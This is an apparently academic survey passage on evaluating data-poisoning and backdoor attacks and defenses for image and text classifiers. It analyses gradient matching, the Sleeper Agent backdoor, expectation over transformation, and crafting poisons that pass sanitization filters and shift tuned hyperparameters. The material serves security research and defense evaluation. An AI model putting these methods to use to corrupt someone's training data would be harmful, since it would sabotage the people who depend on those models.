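$$\max_p\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[s(p,r)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_p\, s(p,r)\Big].$$

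The reason is the same as for choosing an attack for each image in an evasion test.

The gap can be large. Suppose the seeds fall into three equally likely groups, and poisons A, B and C each work on only one group.

| | Seeds in group 1 | Seeds in group 2 | Seeds in group 3 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poison A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Poison B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Poison C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
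| Poison D | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With only the first three poisons available, an attacker who knows the seed always succeeds, while one who doesn't succeeds a third of the time, even if they choose among the poisons at random. Poison D works on 60% of the seeds in every group, so it's the best choice for an attacker who doesn't know the seed, but an attacker who does know it doesn't need D. Knowing the seed therefore changes which poison the attacker should look for, as well as how often the attack succeeds.

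An attacker who knows the seed can also succeed by luck, given enough candidate poisons. Suppose an attacker has 500 poisons that each work on 1% of seeds, independently. Choosing one without knowing the seed gives a 1% chance of success, but an attacker who knows the seed can test all 500, and the chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or 99.3%. An evaluator who crafts a poison on one seed and tests it on the same seed could report near-certain success for a poison that almost never works on other seeds.

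### Secret and public randomness

Knowing the seed helps the attacker, so a defender can gain by keeping it secret. In one simple scheme, this gain can be calculated exactly. A public rule assigns each collected example to one of $k$ parts based on that example alone, and the trainer uses only one part, chosen at random. Assume that training on the clean examples in any part gives a model that classifies the target correctly. The attacker adds $b \le k$ examples.

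Suppose the trainer splits the data into $k$ parts and trains on one chosen at random. If the choice stays secret until the poison is in the data, an attacker with $b$ poisoned examples succeeds with probability at most $b/k$, because those examples can reach at most $b$ parts. If the trainer announces the choice beforehand, the attacker can put all $b$ examples in that part. The bound then no longer holds, and the attack always succeeds if $b$ poisons are enough to fool a model trained on so little data. With 100 parts and 10 poisons, announcing the choice can raise the attack's success rate from at most 10% to 100%.

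But the same trainer could avoid needing a secret by training one model on each of the 100 parts and taking a majority vote. Ten poisons can change at most ten votes, so the attack never succeeds, even if the attacker knows everything about the procedure. This assumes that every clean model is right, which is generous, but the vote doesn't require it. If only 70 of the 100 models would be right about the target without an attack, the vote is still correct despite 19 poisons, because at least 51 correct votes remain. A model drawn at random from those 100 would be wrong 30% of the time even with no attack.

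Random numbers that the trainer publishes before the attack protect no better than a fixed rule, because the attacker can treat them as part of the pipeline. Secret random numbers can protect better, but a defender who relies on them should show that an attacker who doesn't know them couldn't do well on average over their possible values.

### Attacking the average at test time

Athalye and colleagues broke the defense that resized and padded images at random by attacking the average over its random choices. Write $T$ for the distribution of the transformations. The attacker maximizes the average loss:

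$$\max_{x' :\, D(x,x') \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(t(x')),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The method, called expectation over transformation, works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The attacker doesn't have to list all the transformations. At each step they draw a few, compute the gradient for each, and move the image in the average direction.

The resizing defense has 12,528 possible combinations of size and position, and its designers had tried an attack on a small fixed set of them. The resulting images fooled the classifier on those combinations but often failed on others. Tuning a poison to one training seed is the same mistake, because the poison may fail on other seeds.

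Athalye and colleagues also attacked a defense that switches off neurons at random during classification, so the number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The defense's designers had tested it with a single step along a gradient computed from one random draw. Athalye and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step. This gave them useful gradients and reduced accuracy to 0% with pixel changes of up to about 8 levels out of 255.

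A success rate means different things for the two kinds of randomness. A classifier that randomizes its predictions draws new randomness for every input, so an attack with 50% success fools it on about half of the attempts, and an attacker who can submit the same image twice will probably succeed at least once. Training randomness is drawn only once for each model. If the finished model is deterministic, a targeted poison with 50% success has an even chance of producing a model that always misclassifies the target, and otherwise produces one that never does, so submitting the target again doesn't help.

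### Attacking the average over training runs

The poisoner's version of the problem is to find changes $\delta$ to the training data that minimize the average of the attacker's loss $A$ over the models that training might produce:

$$\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_r\Big[A\big(\theta(\delta,r)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta(\delta,r)$ are the weights obtained by training on the poisoned data with seed $r$. An evasion attacker needs one pass through a finished network for each transformation they sample, whereas a poisoner would have to carry out a whole training run and differentiate through it for each sample of $r$, though attackers have found methods that need less computation.

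Huang and colleagues aim to lower the attacker's loss on average over starting weights and the paths that training can take from them. They approximate this average with 24 surrogates at different stages of training. At every crafting step, they copy each surrogate, train the copy for two small steps on data that includes the poisons, and measure its loss on the target with the attacker's label. They then adjust the poisons to lower the average of these 24 losses. Each surrogate then trains for another epoch on clean data, or restarts from new random weights if it has reached the last epoch. They repeat this process for 60 crafting steps.

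Using surrogates at different stages of training matters because the victim trains on the poisons from start to finish. Poisons made on a single surrogate fit that network at that epoch and did not work on new networks. Success rose with the number of surrogates and leveled off at around 24. Reinitializing the surrogates raised success from 51% to 60%. Huang and colleagues call this a modest but significant gain, though if each figure comes from 100 training runs, the difference is only about 1.3 standard errors.

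*Witches' Brew* does without the crowd of surrogates. It uses a method called gradient matching, which starts from the fact that training moves the weights along the gradient of the loss. If the attacker could add the target $x_t$ to the training data with the wrong label $y_{\text{adv}}$, training would move the weights towards that mistake. The attacker isn't allowed to do this, so they alter correctly labeled images until the gradient from those images points the same way. On one trained surrogate with fixed weights $\theta$, they minimize

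$$1 - \cos\Big(\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x_t),\, y_{\text{adv}}\big),\;\; \textstyle\sum_i \nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)\Big),$$

where the $x_i$ are the images to be poisoned and the $y_i$ are their correct labels. Geiping and colleagues prove that training also lowers the attacker's loss if the two gradients stay aligned and the training steps are small enough. They can't guarantee the alignment, because they create it at one set of weights and the victim passes through many others. They did measure it during one victim's training, and it stayed positive throughout.

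One evaluation accounts for randomness in the victim's training by testing poisons on newly trained networks. Each experiment uses ten randomly chosen targets, with one poisoned dataset per target. For CIFAR-10, eight networks are trained on each dataset, each from new random weights. The reported success is averaged over the networks for each target, then over the ten targets.

These tests suggest that random cropping and flipping hinder the attacker more than random weights and shuffles do. With 1% of the images poisoned and changes of up to 16 levels, poisons crafted on one surrogate succeeded 100% of the time on networks with new random weights and shuffles when the victim didn't crop or flip its images. When the victim did, success fell to 32.5%. Geiping and colleagues then raised it to 91.25% by cropping and flipping the poisons at random while crafting them, which is expectation over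 transformation applied to training images.

New starting weights hardly weaken gradient matching in this setting, even though they defeated the poisons that Huang and colleagues made on a single surrogate. The same source of randomness can stop one attack and hardly affect another, so it isn't enough to know that a pipeline is random.

Both methods average a loss rather than the success rate, because a yes-or-no result has no useful gradient. But a poison with a lower average loss can have a lower success rate. Suppose a loss below zero means success. Poison X has a loss of −1 on 90% of seeds and 20 on the rest, for an average of 1.1. Poison Y has a loss of 0.5 on every seed. An attacker who minimizes the average loss would choose Y, which never works, over X, which works 90% of the time. If such an attack fails, the reason may therefore be only that it minimized the average loss instead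 of maximizing the success rate.

### Can a random defense have too many patterns to attack?

Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022) claim in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* that random noise during training defeats adaptive attackers. Their defense adds two kinds of noise to every training image. The first, called friendly noise, is the largest change, within a limit of 16 levels, that leaves the network's answer for that image about the same. This noise stays fixed. The second is random noise, which the trainer draws again each time the image is used. In one version, it moves every pixel up or down by 16 levels.

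The defense did well against gradient matching, an attack that was not designed to counter it. In 20 trials, the attack succeeded 75% of the time on undefended networks and never on defended ones. The defense lowered test accuracy from 93.50% to 91.52%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the defense could account for the friendly noise. They argue that the attacker could not do the same for the random noise, because an image with $p$ pixels has $2^p$ possible noise patterns and the attacker would have to account for all of them. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, which gives about $10^{308}$ patterns.

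The attacker needs a poison that works on average over the noise patterns, so they don't have to check it against every one. They can estimate that average from a sample. The estimate's accuracy depends on the size of the sample and how much the results vary, not on how many patterns are possible. The defender relies on this too. Training for 80 epochs on 50,000 images uses 4 million noise patterns, a tiny fraction of the total, and the network still learns to classify the images.

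With the usual CIFAR-10 settings, random crops and flips alone can produce 162 versions of each image. For 500 poisoned images, that makes $162^{500}$ possible combinations in a single epoch, or more than $10^{1100}$. Geiping and colleagues still raised their attack's success rate from 32.5% to 91.25% by sampling a few of these combinations at a time.

A rough calculation suggests that more pixels could even help the attacker. Suppose a poison's effect were a weighted sum of its 3,072 color values, with every weight equal to 1 or −1. An attacker who shifts each value by 16 levels in the useful direction changes the sum by $16 \times 3072 = 49{,}152$. Independent noise of plus or minus 16 on each value changes the sum by zero on average, with a standard deviation of $16 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or about 887. The attacker's change is about 55 times that standard deviation. With $n$ values the ratio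 is $\sqrt{n}$, so it grows with the number of pixels, as does the number of possible noise patterns.

Real networks aren't weighted sums, and Liu and colleagues have a better argument elsewhere in the paper. They find that effective poisons sit in narrow regions where the training loss rises sharply, so even small changes can make a poison ineffective. If this holds for every poison the attacker could make, the noise lowers the average success of all of them. The defense would then work because no poison does well on average, and its success would not depend on the number $2^p$.

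"Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise" tests an adaptive version of Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack that uses gradient matching. This version adds random noise to the poisons during crafting. A further version also adds friendly noise from earlier runs. Each figure below is an average over 24 poisoned datasets.

| What the attacker allowed for | Success without the defense | Success with the defense |
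| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither kind of noise | 83.48% ± 7.58 | 21.52% ± 8.39 |
| Random noise | 80.25% ± 8.13 | 31.05% ± 9.45 |
| Random and friendly noise | 79.08% ± 8.30 | 30.50% ± 9.40 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the adaptive attacks can't succeed, because the results lie within each other's margins of error. But the attack's average success against the defense rose by 9.5 points, an increase of almost half, and the margins are too wide to tell whether that increase is real. If we treat the two averages as independent, a 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 34. The results are consistent both with an adaptation that does nothing and with one that more than doubles the attack's success.

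The margins also exactly match $\sqrt{S(1-S)/24}$, where $S$ is the average success rate, which treats each dataset as a single coin toss. Yet each dataset's result was a success rate over 1,000 test images with the trigger. If those rates varied less than coin tosses would, the true margins are narrower than those in the table, and the rise may be real. If they did vary like coin tosses, the experiment would need about 330 datasets per attack to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size.

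A better experiment would give three attackers the same defended pipeline. The first ignores the noise. The second crafts its poisons on surrogates trained with the defense, averaging over many fresh draws of the noise at each crafting step. The third knows the victim's exact noise and the rest of its seed. The evaluator would test the first two attackers on many victims with new seeds, and the third on victims with the seeds it was given.

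If the second attacker does much better than the first, the claim about $2^p$ patterns is false. If the second fails and the third succeeds, keeping the random numbers secret is protecting the model, at least against that method of averaging. If all three fail, the defense may be good, but not because the noise is hidden. Repeating the second attack with 1, 10 and 100 draws at each step would also help. If success is still rising at 100 draws, the evaluator hasn't yet measured the attack at its strongest.

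### Differences between seeds and differences between targets

An average success rate usually covers many targets and many seeds, and success can vary across the two for unrelated reasons. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took the first 100 airplane images in the CIFAR-10 test set and tried to get each one classified as each of the nine other classes. Each of the 900 gradient-matching attacks poisoned 1% of the data and had eight runs from different random starting weights.

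The attack's average success rate was 78.94%, but few cases were close to that average. It succeeded in all eight runs in 58.67% of cases, and in fewer than 40% of runs (at most three) in 17.44%.

The cases must differ in how easy they are to attack, because luck with the seeds can't explain this spread. If every case had the same 78.94% chance of success in every run, about 136 of the 900 would succeed in all eight runs and about 12 would succeed in three or fewer. Xu and colleagues found about 528 and 157. Eight runs per case can't show exactly how much the cases differ, since a case with a true success rate of only 70% will still succeed in all eight about 6% of the time. If Xu and colleagues made new poisons for each run, some of the variation within a case comes from the attacker's randomness rather than the victim's.

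Two attacks with the same average success rate can pose different threats if one varies across seeds and the other across targets. Suppose the first works on every target with half of the seeds, and the second works on half of the targets with every seed, so both average 50%. If the company retrains five times on the same poisoned data, the first attack has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once on any given target. Retraining doesn't help the second attack, but an attacker who can identify the vulnerable targets and is free to choose among them will always succeed.

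If a poisoning attack succeeds only with some training seeds, the defender can train several models with different seeds and look for inputs on which they disagree. This doesn't work when the attack succeeds with every seed, because all the models make the same mistake.

### Hard targets and easy targets

Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should judge an attack on the hardest targets. They reason that security claims concern the worst case, and that an average over random targets includes many easy ones, which makes the attack look stronger than it is. To find the hard targets without attacking them, they train 100 clean networks for 40 epochs each and record how often the networks classify each image correctly across all epochs. Images that the networks classify correctly early and consistently ought to be harder to poison.

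The experiment compared the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring images in each class. Among airplanes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the highest-scoring images and 93.83% of the time on the lowest-scoring ones. Attacks succeeded 22.22% of the time on one car that clean networks classified correctly 99.88% of the time, and 90.28% of the time on another that they classified correctly 67.75% of the time.

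The attack succeeded on a third car, at the easy end of the scale, 98.61% of the time, but clean networks had classified it correctly in only 2.75% of their predictions. An attacker hardly needs poison to have such an image misclassified. In a later part of the study, Xu and colleagues removed 1,135 of 9,000 target-label pairs because a clean model already gave the attacker's label. Most of those pairs probably involved low-scoring images, so the poison may not account for all of the 93.83%.

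The difference also appeared in a fairer comparison, in which Xu and colleagues used only images that every clean model classified correctly at the end of training. In this separate test, the victim trained only the last layer of a pretrained network. One attack succeeded on 49.8% of the high-scoring images and 94.7% of the low-scoring ones, and another on 1.2% and 28.4%, respectively. Adding more poison didn't make up for the difficulty of the high-scoring images either. For ten of them, raising the share of poisoned data from 1% to 5% increased success only from 64% to 73%.

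The score is less useful away from the extremes. Among 200 airplanes chosen at random, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14. The score also failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. For one pair of classes, the attack succeeded on 66% of the high-scoring images and 25% of the low-scoring ones, the opposite of what the score predicted. Xu and colleagues suspect that the networks had too few examples of each class to learn it properly.

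Hard targets are a good test of a claim that an attack works on whatever target the attacker needs, but a claim that a defense stops targeted poisoning should be tested on the easiest target, because an attacker who can choose will pick that one if the defense fails on it. Geiping and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a luggage scanner to pass a particular bag as safe. If that person can use any of twenty bags, the scanner's safety depends on the bag that is easiest to poison. If only one particular bag will do, the relevant measure is the success rate for that bag, which can't be read from results on the easiest or hardest target.

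Xu and colleagues apply this reasoning to protection, advising defenders to find the most vulnerable inputs and give them extra checks. They don't extend it to evaluating defenses, but it extends naturally if the evaluator takes two precautions. The test should include only targets that clean models classify correctly, so that ordinary errors aren't blamed on the defense. The evaluator should also look for easy targets with the defense applied during training, because the defense may protect previously vulnerable images and expose others.

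If an evaluator picks the easiest targets by their measured success, the choice depends partly on the random seeds used in training. Suppose 100 targets all have a true success rate of 50%, and the evaluator trains eight models for each. There is a 97% chance that, for at least one target, the attack succeeds on seven or eight of the models. Reporting that target's result would make the attack look far stronger than it is, and reporting the lowest result would make it look far weaker. The evaluator should choose the targets with one set of training runs and measure the attack's success on another.

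## Defense settings that depend on the data

Even if training involved no randomness, an attacker could know how a defense works without knowing the numerical settings it will use. Suppose a defender discards training examples that lie far from their class average and trains a classifier on the rest. This procedure doesn't specify how far is too far, so the defender also needs a selection rule, such as setting the cutoff to remove 5% of each class. Applying the rule to a particular dataset produces a value, such as a cutoff of 3.2. Someone who "knows the defense" might know the procedure, the selection rule, or the value.

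In evasion the difference hardly matters, because the values are already part of the finished model and no choice of input will change them.

A poisoner's examples are among the data that the rule works on. Write $D_c$ for the clean data, $D_p$ for the poisons and $R$ for the selection rule. The value is then

$$v = R(D_c \cup D_p),$$

so there is no final value until the attacker has chosen the poisons, and nobody could hand it over beforehand. But an attacker who knows $R$ and $D_c$ can compute $v$ for any poisons they are considering. That is more useful than a single number computed on clean data, which may be out of date as soon as the poisons go in.

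### A filter that the poison can move

Suppose each example is a single number, the clean examples of a class average 0, and a filter removes everything farther than $r$ from the class mean. If the defender fixes the mean at 0 before collecting any data, a poison can sit at $r$ but no farther out. If the defender computes the mean from the collected data, and a share $e$ of the class consists of identical poisons at $p$, the mean moves to $ep$. The poisons survive as long as

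$$p - ep \le r, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p \le \frac{r}{1-e}.$$

With $r = 3$, the limit is 3.33 when poisons make up 10% of the class and 4.29 when they make up 30%. The attacker has to get past the filter but also has some control over its position.

The shifted filter also removes more clean examples. At 30% poisons the mean is about 1.29, so the filter removes clean examples below −1.71. If the clean examples follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, that is about 4% of them, compared with about 0.1% on that side before the shift. Removing them moves the mean closer to the poisons, so running the filter again doesn't help. Using the median would help somewhat, because it doesn't shift when the poisons move farther out. Under the same assumptions, measuring distance from the median lowers the limit at 30% poisons from 4.29 to 3.57.

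An attacker who knew only the clean mean would have put the poisons at 3, where they would have survived but done less damage than they could have. Relying on a clean value can also make an attack fail. Suppose the mean stays at 0 but the defender sets the cutoff so that the filter removes the farthest 5% of all examples. On clean data the cutoff is 1.96. If poisons make up 30% of the data and lie just inside the cutoff, the whole 5% has to come from the clean examples, and the cutoff falls to 1.80. An attacker who relied on the clean cutoff and put every poison at 1.95 could lose them all if the filter discards tied examples together.

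### Certifying a filter against every attack

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, compared filters that the poisons can't affect with filters that they can. The attacker wants to raise overall error, knows the defender's algorithm and the clean data, and may add $\epsilon$ poisons for every clean example. A 30% budget therefore means 30 poisons per 100 clean examples, or 23% of the total.

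Their defender uses two filters. The sphere filter removes examples too far from their class mean, as in the one-number example. The slab filter measures distance only along the line joining the two class means. The defender then trains a support vector machine on the examples that pass both filters.

For a fixed filter, Steinhardt and colleagues could bound the damage from every attack within the budget without listing the attacks. Let $F$ be the set of examples that the filter permits, $n$ the number of clean examples, and $\ell$ the loss on one example, which is never negative. If all the poisons lie in $F$, training picks the weights $\hat\theta$ with the lowest total loss on clean data plus poisons. No other weights $\theta$ can do better on that total, and at any given $\theta$ each poison adds at most the loss of the worst permitted example. So for every $\theta$,

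$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{D_c}\ell(\hat\theta; x,y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{D_c}\ell(\theta; x,y) \;+\; \epsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta; x,y).$$

The left side is the damage, and the right side doesn't depend on which poisons the attacker picked. Suppose someone finds weights with an average clean loss of 0.03 and a loss of at most 0.2 on every permitted example. With a 30% budget, no attack can then raise the clean loss above $0.03 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.09$.

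To tighten the bound, Steinhardt and colleagues repeatedly find the worst permitted example for the current weights and adjust the weights to reduce the loss on it. The examples they collect form an actual attack. If this attack does nearly as much damage as the bound allows, a cleverer one could do little more. A failed adaptive attack can't give this assurance, since the attacker may have missed a better attack.

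The guarantee is approximate. It covers loss on the clean training data, which should be close to the loss on new data if the model is suitably regularized. It also assumes the defender keeps all the clean examples, but a real filter discards some.

Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the defender the true class means, which no real defender has. On MNIST-1-7 (handwritten ones and sevens) and Dogfish (dog and fish photos), the bound on the loss stayed below 0.1 with a 30% budget, and test error never exceeded 4%. On IMDB, a collection of movie reviews, a budget of only 3% raised test error from 12% to 23%. They attribute this to the large number of irrelevant words, which give the attacker many ways to create poisoned data that passes the filter.

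When the means were then computed from the poisoned data, the defense still held up on MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish with budgets of up to 5%. With 30%, test error rose by 36 percentage points on MNIST-1-7 and by 32 on Dogfish. Almost all the MNIST-1-7 poisons were in one place. They pulled their class mean toward them, which rotated the line between the two means and the slab along with it. The defense then treated a spot far on the other side of the opposite class as normal.

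The bound is also harder to compute for filters that depend on the data. With a fixed filter, the evaluator can search for the worst poisoned examples one at a time. When the filter depends on the data, whether one poisoned example gets through depends on all the others, so the evaluator has to choose them jointly, and the attack and the bound may no longer match. The experiment shows why "the attacker knows the filter" is too vague a description. The same procedure kept MNIST-1-7 safe when the defender had the true means, but left it highly vulnerable when the means were computed from the data.

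### Designing poisons to pass the filter

A year later the same researchers took the attacker's side. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, wrote the filter into the poisoner's optimization problem as a constraint. Let $\beta$ be the numbers that the filter computes from the data, such as class means, and let $F_\beta$ be the examples that it then permits. The attacker solves

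$$\max_{D_p}\; \text{error}(\hat\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \beta = B(D_c \cup D_p), \quad \hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta L\big(\theta;\, (D_c\cup D_p)\cap F_\beta\big),$$

with a limit on the number of poisons. Here $B$ is the calculation that fits the filter to the data. The poisons therefore affect the weights in two ways, as training examples and through the filter.

Koh and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the clean training data, the training procedure and even the test data. They acknowledge that a real attacker may know less, but want defenses to hold up against one who knows all of this. In a separate test on Enron, a collection of spam and ordinary email, they withheld the test data from the attacker. Their strongest attack then raised the error to 19.0% instead of 23.7%.

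The full problem is too hard to solve exactly, so the attacker first fits the filter to the clean data and looks for the best poisons that it permits. The attacker can then refit the filter to the clean data plus those poisons, search again, and repeat. In the one-number example with 30% poisons, the attacker first places the poisons at 3, which moves the mean to 0.9 and the filter's limit to 3.9. Moving the poisons to 3.9 raises the limit to 4.17, and further rounds approach 4.29.

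On Enron, with a budget of 3%, refitting added only a few percentage points to the error, because so few poisons hardly move a class mean. On MNIST-1-7, with a budget of 30%, the attack raised error by 1.1 points without refitting and by 7.5 points with it. An evaluator who ran only the version without refitting would have found almost no damage. Even 7.5 points is far below the 36 points from the 2017 attack, which used a method built specifically to move the means. Koh and colleagues suggest that badly chosen step sizes or starting points may explain the gap.

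The settings of other filters shift much more easily. One of the five filters that Koh and colleagues tested removes examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbor. Its settings are the entire dataset, including the poisons, so a cluster of six or more nearly identical poisons gets through because each has at least five close neighbors. Koh and colleagues prove that clustering needn't weaken the attack. For a two-class support vector machine with a fixed filter of a suitable shape, two distinct poisons, one for each class and copied as often as necessary, can produce any weights that a more varied set could.

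A filter that removes examples with high training loss is harder for the attacker to evade, because the loss depends on a model that the poisons will change. To get around this, Koh and colleagues first choose the weights they want the defender to end up with, called decoy parameters, and then allow only poisons that have a low loss under those weights. If the attack works, the defender's weights will be close to the decoy parameters, so the poisons will have a low loss under them too and pass the filter. The loss filter limited one attack to 10.0% error on Enron without decoy parameters, but the attack reached 23.7% with them.

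The main tests used a poisoning budget of 3%. The defender fitted each filter to the poisoned data, then used it to remove 5% of every class. Test error rose from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. The attacker prepared one set of poisons against all five filters, and Koh and colleagues judged it by its result against the most effective filter. This supports only a limited version of the claim that one set of poisons beats every defense, because the attacker knew the five defenses in advance.

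### Tuning on poisoned data

Koh and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew the strength of the defender's regularization, a penalty on large weights that makes a model less sensitive to individual examples. They chose this strength by cross-validation, training on part of the clean data and checking on the rest. They note in a footnote that a real defender would have only the poisoned data to tune on. So in their experiments, the poisons affected the filter but not the regularization strength.

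To test how much the exact value mattered, poisons were prepared for a strength of 0.09, and the defender could then use anything from 0.009 to 0.9. At the low end, error against the sphere filter fell below 10% under one attack but still reached 22% under another. This tests an attacker who has the wrong value, but not one who knows how the defender will pick the value and plans for it.

Holding the regularization strength fixed can make a defense look worse or better than it is. In a simple example, training sets a model's only weight to $w = m/(1+\lambda)$, where $m$ is the average of the training data and $\lambda \ge 0$ is the regularization strength. The clean data average 1, which is also the correct weight, and the error is $(w-1)^2$. The attacker can use poison to pull the average either up to 2 or down to 0.2. The defender either leaves $\lambda$ at 0, the best value for the clean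 data, or tunes it on a few trusted examples that average 1.

| | Error with $\lambda$ fixed at 0 | Error with $\lambda$ tuned on trusted data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upward poison | 1 | 0 |
| Downward poison | 0.64 | 0.64 |

With $\lambda$ fixed, the upward poison is stronger, and an evaluator would report an error of 1. But a defender who tunes $\lambda$ will raise it to 1 and undo that poison completely. If the evaluator tries the same poison on the tuned pipeline, the defense looks perfect. An attacker who knows the tuning rule will pull the average down instead. Regularization only shrinks the weight, so it can't repair that damage, and the error is 0.64.

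The protection depends on the trusted examples. If the defender tunes on held-out data with the same share of upward poison, the held-out average is also 2. Tuning then leaves $\lambda$ at 0, and the error is 1 again.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, studied this problem with real classifiers. A hyperparameter is a setting, such as $\lambda$, that ordinary training doesn't learn. Earlier poisoning attacks had treated it as a constant however much poison the attacker added. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues include its selection in the problem:

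$$\min_{\lambda}\,\max_{D_p}\; L(D_{\text{val}},\, w^\star) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w^\star \in \arg\min_w L(D_c\cup D_p,\, \lambda,\, w).$$

$D_{\text{val}}$ is a small validation set that the defender trusts. The attacker tries to raise the loss on it and the defender tries to lower it. As the formula is written, the defender commits to $\lambda$ before the attacker responds. This can't be better for the defender than tuning $\lambda$ after the poison arrives. In practice, the optimization adjusts the poisons and $\lambda$ together in small steps, and may end up at a solution that isn't the best for either side.

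The experiments used logistic regression on three two-class image tasks, with four ways of setting $\lambda$. With a very small $\lambda$, or one tuned on clean data, the attacks raised test error sharply. With a very large $\lambda$, error rose only slightly, but it was already high without an attack. When $\lambda$ was learned along with the poisons, the classifier matched the clean-tuned one on clean data and roughly matched the one with a very large $\lambda$ under heavy poisoning. The learned value rose as the share of poison grew.

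They conclude that attacks on a constant $\lambda$ make regularization look less effective than it is. This holds for a defender who has trusted data and retunes $\lambda$ for each dataset. It doesn't apply to one who tunes once and keeps the value, or who has only the collected data to tune on. Geiping and colleagues looked for a defense that needs no trusted data, because once an attacker has access to the data supply, the defender may not be able to tell which examples are clean.

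Koh and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because stronger regularization generally made their attacks against the sphere filter more damaging. They suggest that a heavily regularized model cannot easily fit both the clean examples and the poisons, so it does worse on the clean ones. Their poisons had to pass a filter and were prepared for one value of $\lambda$, whereas Carnerero-Cano and colleagues had no filter and prepared new poisons for each setting. So whether regularization helps against poisoning depends on the rest of the pipeline.

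*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, a longer paper by Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), extends the approach to neural networks and lets the attacker's goal differ from the defender's. Its attacker knows both the training algorithm and the procedure for selecting hyperparameters, the kind of knowledge an adaptive poisoner needs when settings depend on the data. The paper also assumes that the attacker knows all the training data, which it describes as usually unrealistic but necessary for studying the worst case.

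### Settings that no defender could choose

Sometimes a setting comes from knowledge of the attack rather than from the data or a guess made in advance. When Geiping and colleagues compared their defense with several filters, they gave the filters the exact number of poisons in the training set. They did this to be fair to the filters, but they say a defender wouldn't know that number in practice.

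In one comparison, the attacker poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images, and the victim retrained only the last layer of a network. The attack always succeeded without a defense. Two of the filters reduced its success to 0%, and Geiping and colleagues' own defense reduced it to 10%. We can learn little from this about how well the filters would work if the defender had to guess the number of poisons. If a filter removes the 500 most suspicious images, an attacker who knows this can add 1,000 poisons, and at least 500 will remain. The comparison couldn't include such an attacker, because the filter would then have been set to remove 1,000 images.

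Setting a filter to the true number of poisons also hides how much good data it could remove in practice. When that number is zero, the filter removes nothing, so it looks harmless on clean data. A real defender who prepares for up to 1,000 poisons may throw out 1,000 good images from every clean dataset. A similar concern applies to Lu and colleagues' test of Sever, where they set the filter to remove the same share of examples as the attacker had added.

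Geiping and colleagues' defense also has an important setting, the fraction $s$ of each training batch used to simulate poisons. In the same comparison, the attack succeeded in 90% of trials with $s = 0.25$, 70% with $s = 0.5$ and 10% with $s = 0.75$. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 91.2% to 88.6% over that range. Geiping and colleagues used 0.75 against all the targeted attacks, so an attacker could at least know the value in advance.

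A defender can't tune $s$ against the real attack, because they don't know its target. If they tuned it only for ordinary accuracy, they would prefer the weakest of the three settings. They could simulate attacks on targets they choose and pick the value of $s$ that stops those attacks, but then the simulated attacks and the required accuracy would be part of the selection rule.

Researchers often leave out the rule for choosing a defense's hyperparameters. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that researchers had considered an adaptive attacker for about 58% of the defenses. In the papers and code they examined, researchers had mostly chosen hyperparameters by experiment, with no clear strategy for choosing them in an unfamiliar situation.

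Abad and colleagues also ran about 15 of the defenses on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with the settings in their published code. Attack success varied widely between datasets. With Metasift, attack success on ImageNet fell to nearly zero and ordinary accuracy stayed at roughly 66 to 80%, but on CIFAR-100, a smaller dataset with 100 classes, ordinary accuracy averaged only about 12%.

To measure this variation, they computed the average distance of each defense's attack success rates on the three datasets from their mean. A low score means consistent results, but not necessarily good ones, since a defense that fails everywhere also scores zero. Three defenses scored near zero. Two of them reduced ordinary accuracy on ImageNet to almost nothing, and the third failed completely there.

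These results don't isolate the effect of the hyperparameters, because the datasets also differ in difficulty and the attacks work better on some than on others. Isolating it would require tuning each defense on each dataset and comparing the results with those from the default settings. Abad and colleagues kept the defaults to make the comparison fair, and say that this probably made several defenses look worse than they are. They advise researchers who tune defenses to put the same effort into each one.

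Tuning each defense with equal effort makes a comparison fairer, but it doesn't make the defenses ready for an adaptive attack. If researchers try twenty settings and report the one that best stops a known attack, they have used information that the defender won't have. An attacker also can't prepare for the defense on a new dataset, because nobody has specified which setting it would use there.

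### What a defense paper has to specify

An adaptive attack on a defense is well defined only if someone could take a poisoned dataset that the defense's designers have never seen and work out what the defender would do with it. The defender may still draw secret random numbers, in which case the attacker works with the average over them. A paper therefore has to specify:

- the source of every setting, which may be a constant, the collected data or a separate trusted set;
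- the rule for each setting that isn't constant, including the values it tries, the score it uses to compare them and what it does about ties;
- the order of the steps, such as whether the defender tunes before or after filtering and whether the filter is refitted once some examples have gone;
- the size and origin of any trusted data, and whether the attacker can see or change them;
- any assumption about the attack itself, such as a limit on the number of poisons, which has to stay the same when the attacker changes tactics.

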